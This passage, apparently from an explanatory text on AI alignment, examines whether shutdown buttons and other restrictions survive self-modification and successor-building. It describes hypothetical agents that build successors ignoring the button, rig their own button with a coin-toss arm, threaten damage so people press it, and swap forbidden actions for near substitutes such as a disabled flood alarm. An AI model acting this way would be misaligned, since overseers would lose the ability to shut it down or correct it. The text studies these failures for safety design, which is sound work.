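The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because the compensation fully offsets the damage. By Theorem 6, it makes this choice however small the saving and however large the loss. This follows from Theorem 5, since an agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button gains nothing from building machines that respond to it.

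An indifferent agent has a weak reason not to build machines that resist the button, because resisting takes effort that could go into construction. It may therefore pass on its lack of resistance, but it won't give up anything to make those machines obey the button.

Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure. But in a paper from the same year, Armstrong concedes that his agent could create subagents without the component that updates their values, though he thought a small tweak might solve the problem. He seems right that the agent could do this, because one of his lemmas shows that it doesn't care about actions that affect only how well its future function will do. Leaving the updating component out of a subagent can be such an action.

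In 2010, Armstrong thought it evident that an indifferent AI would replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, unless it had some special reason not to, but he warned that this was not automatically true. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* that for most safety measures, it may be enough for the agent to leave them alone. If the measure is part of the agent's own code, however, the agent needs a positive motivation to keep it, because otherwise it will tend to leave that code out of its next version. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment research, accordingly sets the goal of an agent that wants to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself.

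#### Rigging the news

Compensation can also give an agent a reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but the agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is based on a value of 10. The agent builds the arm because doing so is worth 10 rather than 5.

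An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing damage after every disappointing result, so that people press the button for it. Armstrong's random event, X, removes this incentive. If the arm presses the button after tails, his formula compares the shutdown with worlds in which the coin also landed tails and X blocked the signal, so the compensation is based on 0.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might also solve this problem. They expected the successor problem to be harder, because the compensation itself causes it. The agent would have to value passing on its obedience, and someone would have to decide how much. If it values this above everything else, it might spend most of its resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. If it values this only up to a limit, a large enough gain will outweigh it. They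 found no function that met all five requirements.

### Substitutes for a forbidden change

Designers could also leave the agent's goal unchanged and penalize the agent for building others without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still have an incentive to look for something that has the same effect but isn't covered by the penalty. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, instead of turning down the heat.

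*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* extends the argument to restrictions. The post describes an AI that maximises a reward "subject to these constraints" and tends to choose a strategy very similar to the forbidden one. Suppose the greenhouse robot's flood alarm uses computing time, so the robot values deleting it at 10 and keeping it at 8. The designers forbid deletion. The robot can still run the alarm once a year (9.9), set it to respond only to two metres of water (9.8) or disconnect it from the valve (9.7). If the designers forbid one of these, the robot chooses the next best, and it keeps a working alarm only when they have forbidden all the alternatives it values more.

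Substitution happens when the robot chooses the best option it has left, as the constraint rule requires. The robot doesn't need to treat the restriction as an obstacle and plan to remove it, as Omohundro feared an agent might. The options most like a forbidden one tend to be good for the same reasons. Similarly, when a new tax rule closes one loophole, companies can move to a similar one.

The argument holds only if there are too many similar options to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role. A list of permitted changes is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it excludes substitutes that nobody thought of. Melo and colleagues' approved operations have this advantage, but only for changes that count as self-modification.

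### Whether strong optimisation wears restrictions away

Some alignment researchers claim more broadly that any property of a highly capable agent will eventually disappear unless something preserves it. They argue that such an agent has to keep learning, and that its goals influence what it keeps and what it rebuilds. They expect the learning to change even the parts of the agent's thinking that its designers considered fundamental.

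The property can be lost even if the agent isn't trying to remove it. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of leaving out a flood alarm that served none of the robot's goals, the alarm would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites.

The weakest step in the argument is from learning to fundamental change. A program that learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, constantly changes its beliefs without changing the rule. A capable agent may also see little point in repeatedly rebuilding itself from the ground up. Defenders reply that a program able to rewrite itself might move its real reasoning elsewhere and leave the original mechanism in place but no longer doing anything important. That could happen, but the argument gives no reason to expect it at any particular speed, and the 1% above is only an illustration.

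The claim also applies only to properties that nothing maintains. If a gate on a separate machine rejects every version that lacks an alarm, it maintains the alarm even if the robot has no use for it. Erosion is therefore a strong reason not to rely on a safety routine that is only in the agent's code, but a weaker objection to a gate the agent can't reach. Such a gate still has to cover every way the agent could build a successor.

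### Agents that never consider removing the restriction

An agent may have no motive to escape a restriction if its search never represents the options the restriction excludes. A chess program that generates only legal moves doesn't search for ways to play illegal ones. This fits Soares and colleagues' argument that if a search would harm people if it succeeded, designers should build a system that doesn't run it.

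Leaving an option out of an agent's search is easiest when designers control everything the agent can represent. A general planner that can reason about computers can also represent "a program on the other computer that controls the valves". It may notice that it never considers certain plans and look for another way to explore them. This approach therefore works well for a narrow agent, but with a general one, designers have to leave out every description of the same option.

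#### Alignment that does not depend on reflection

A capable agent may not need to think about its own design at all. An agent is *unreflectively aligned* if it behaves as its designers want but might stop doing so if it thought its values through. Developers seem to aim for this when they train language models in the usual way. The training makes a model helpful and harmless in more situations, without establishing what the model would value after long reflection.

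This is an easier target because the designers don't have to specify the right values precisely enough to survive any amount of reflection, and they can hope to correct the model later. But they have to keep it from following certain lines of thought.

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether more capable language models might follow those lines of thought anyway. Their concern starts with the useful skill of stepping back from an approach that isn't working. For example, an agent that keeps tightening the same bolt on a broken greenhouse pump should notice that it would replace the pump if it reconsidered its priorities. Lucassen and colleagues call this hypothetical change of mind a *counterfactual priority change*.

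The same skill could apply to the goal of doing what the operators ask. If the agent would abandon that goal after thinking about its values, the signal that makes it stop tightening the bolt also makes it reconsider obedience. The danger therefore arises only if the agent is good at stepping back when its priorities would change and its preferences are unstable enough that reflection would change them.

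Lucassen and colleagues developed preliminary tests for these two risk factors and ran three experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Larger and more capable models tended to show more of both factors, which was early evidence that the risk might grow with capability. But the tests measured the factors separately, and a model can have both without ever stepping back to consider its instructions. The models also came from a single company and are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

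People are a partial counterexample. They give up on a jammed door within seconds but can spend years in a career they would abandon if they thought about it properly. An agent could perhaps be equally useful while rarely questioning its highest goals. But hard research fails more often than most careers do, and repeated failure makes people question why they are doing the work at all. The agents that designers most want for difficult research may therefore be the most likely to question their highest goals.

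Designers could train an agent to notice recent mistakes quickly but be slow to question its larger aims, and restart it when it got stuck. The agent would waste some time on hopeless projects. The approach might work if the designers could tell the two kinds of reconsideration apart, and if the agent did not put more and more effort into getting around its reluctance to question its aims.

### Whether a constraint needs the agent's endorsement

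An agent endorses a restriction if its own evaluation favours keeping it, even when that means giving something up. The induction doesn't require endorsement. A restriction can last without it if a gate that the agent can't alter covers every way the agent could produce or influence a successor. This is a realistic aim for a simple agent, such as a watering robot with three valves.

No known gate comes close to such coverage for an agent that writes software, hires people and advises its own maintainers. Whether its successors keep the restriction then depends largely on what the agent chooses to build when nothing checks it. Theorem 6 shows that an agent indifferent to whether its successors are restricted will drop the restriction to save any amount of effort, so the agent has to value passing it on. Designers still have to work out how much the agent should be willing to give up to do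 so.
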